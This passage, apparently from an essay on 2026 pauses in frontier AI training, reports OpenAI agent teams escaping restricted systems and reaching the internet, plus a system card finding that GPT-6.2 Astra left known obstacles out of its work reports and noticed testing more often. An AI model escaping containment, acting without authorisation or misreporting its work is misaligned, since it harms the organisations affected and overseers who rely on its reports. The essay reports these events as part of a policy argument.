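| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |

During the September pause, OpenAI looked for weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and they succeeded. The agents found unknown faults in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, moved between computers and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed the faults and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without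 its monitors noticing. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 23 October, the company disclosed that training had resumed and said it had barred its models from the internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI said its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But they had little effect on what customers could buy. In *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Engadget guessed in September that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while, but its successor came 75 days later. GPT-6 Astra had come a little under two months after GPT-5.6, so the September pause and the cancelled release may have delayed OpenAI's next model by about three weeks.

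The new model was also more capable in areas that matter for safety. In its safety report on the release, known as the system card, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first model the company has released with that rating. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes other findings from the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had given poor reporting as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its test results less reliable.

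### Who could hold everyone back?

A company that stops alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It later launched GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, claiming it beat Anthropic's best Fable model at professional work at a much lower cost.

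Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a collective slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators let outsiders see what a company is doing, but only the other two measures would slow anyone down, and those depend on rivals and governments.

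The US government declined to help with that. President Donald Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors but sets no limit on capability.

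The 2026 pauses were therefore delays. OpenAI stopped until it had repaired particular faults, and it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, so it could expect to restart within weeks. The conditions in the superintelligence statement could take far longer to meet, because scientists might need decades to agree that superintelligence would be safe, or might never agree, and no single company could declare the question settled. A ban on those terms could produce a plateau as long as the one in airliner speeds, but it would have to hold back companies that expect to profit from going further. Most airlines expected to lose money on every supersonic aircraft they bought.
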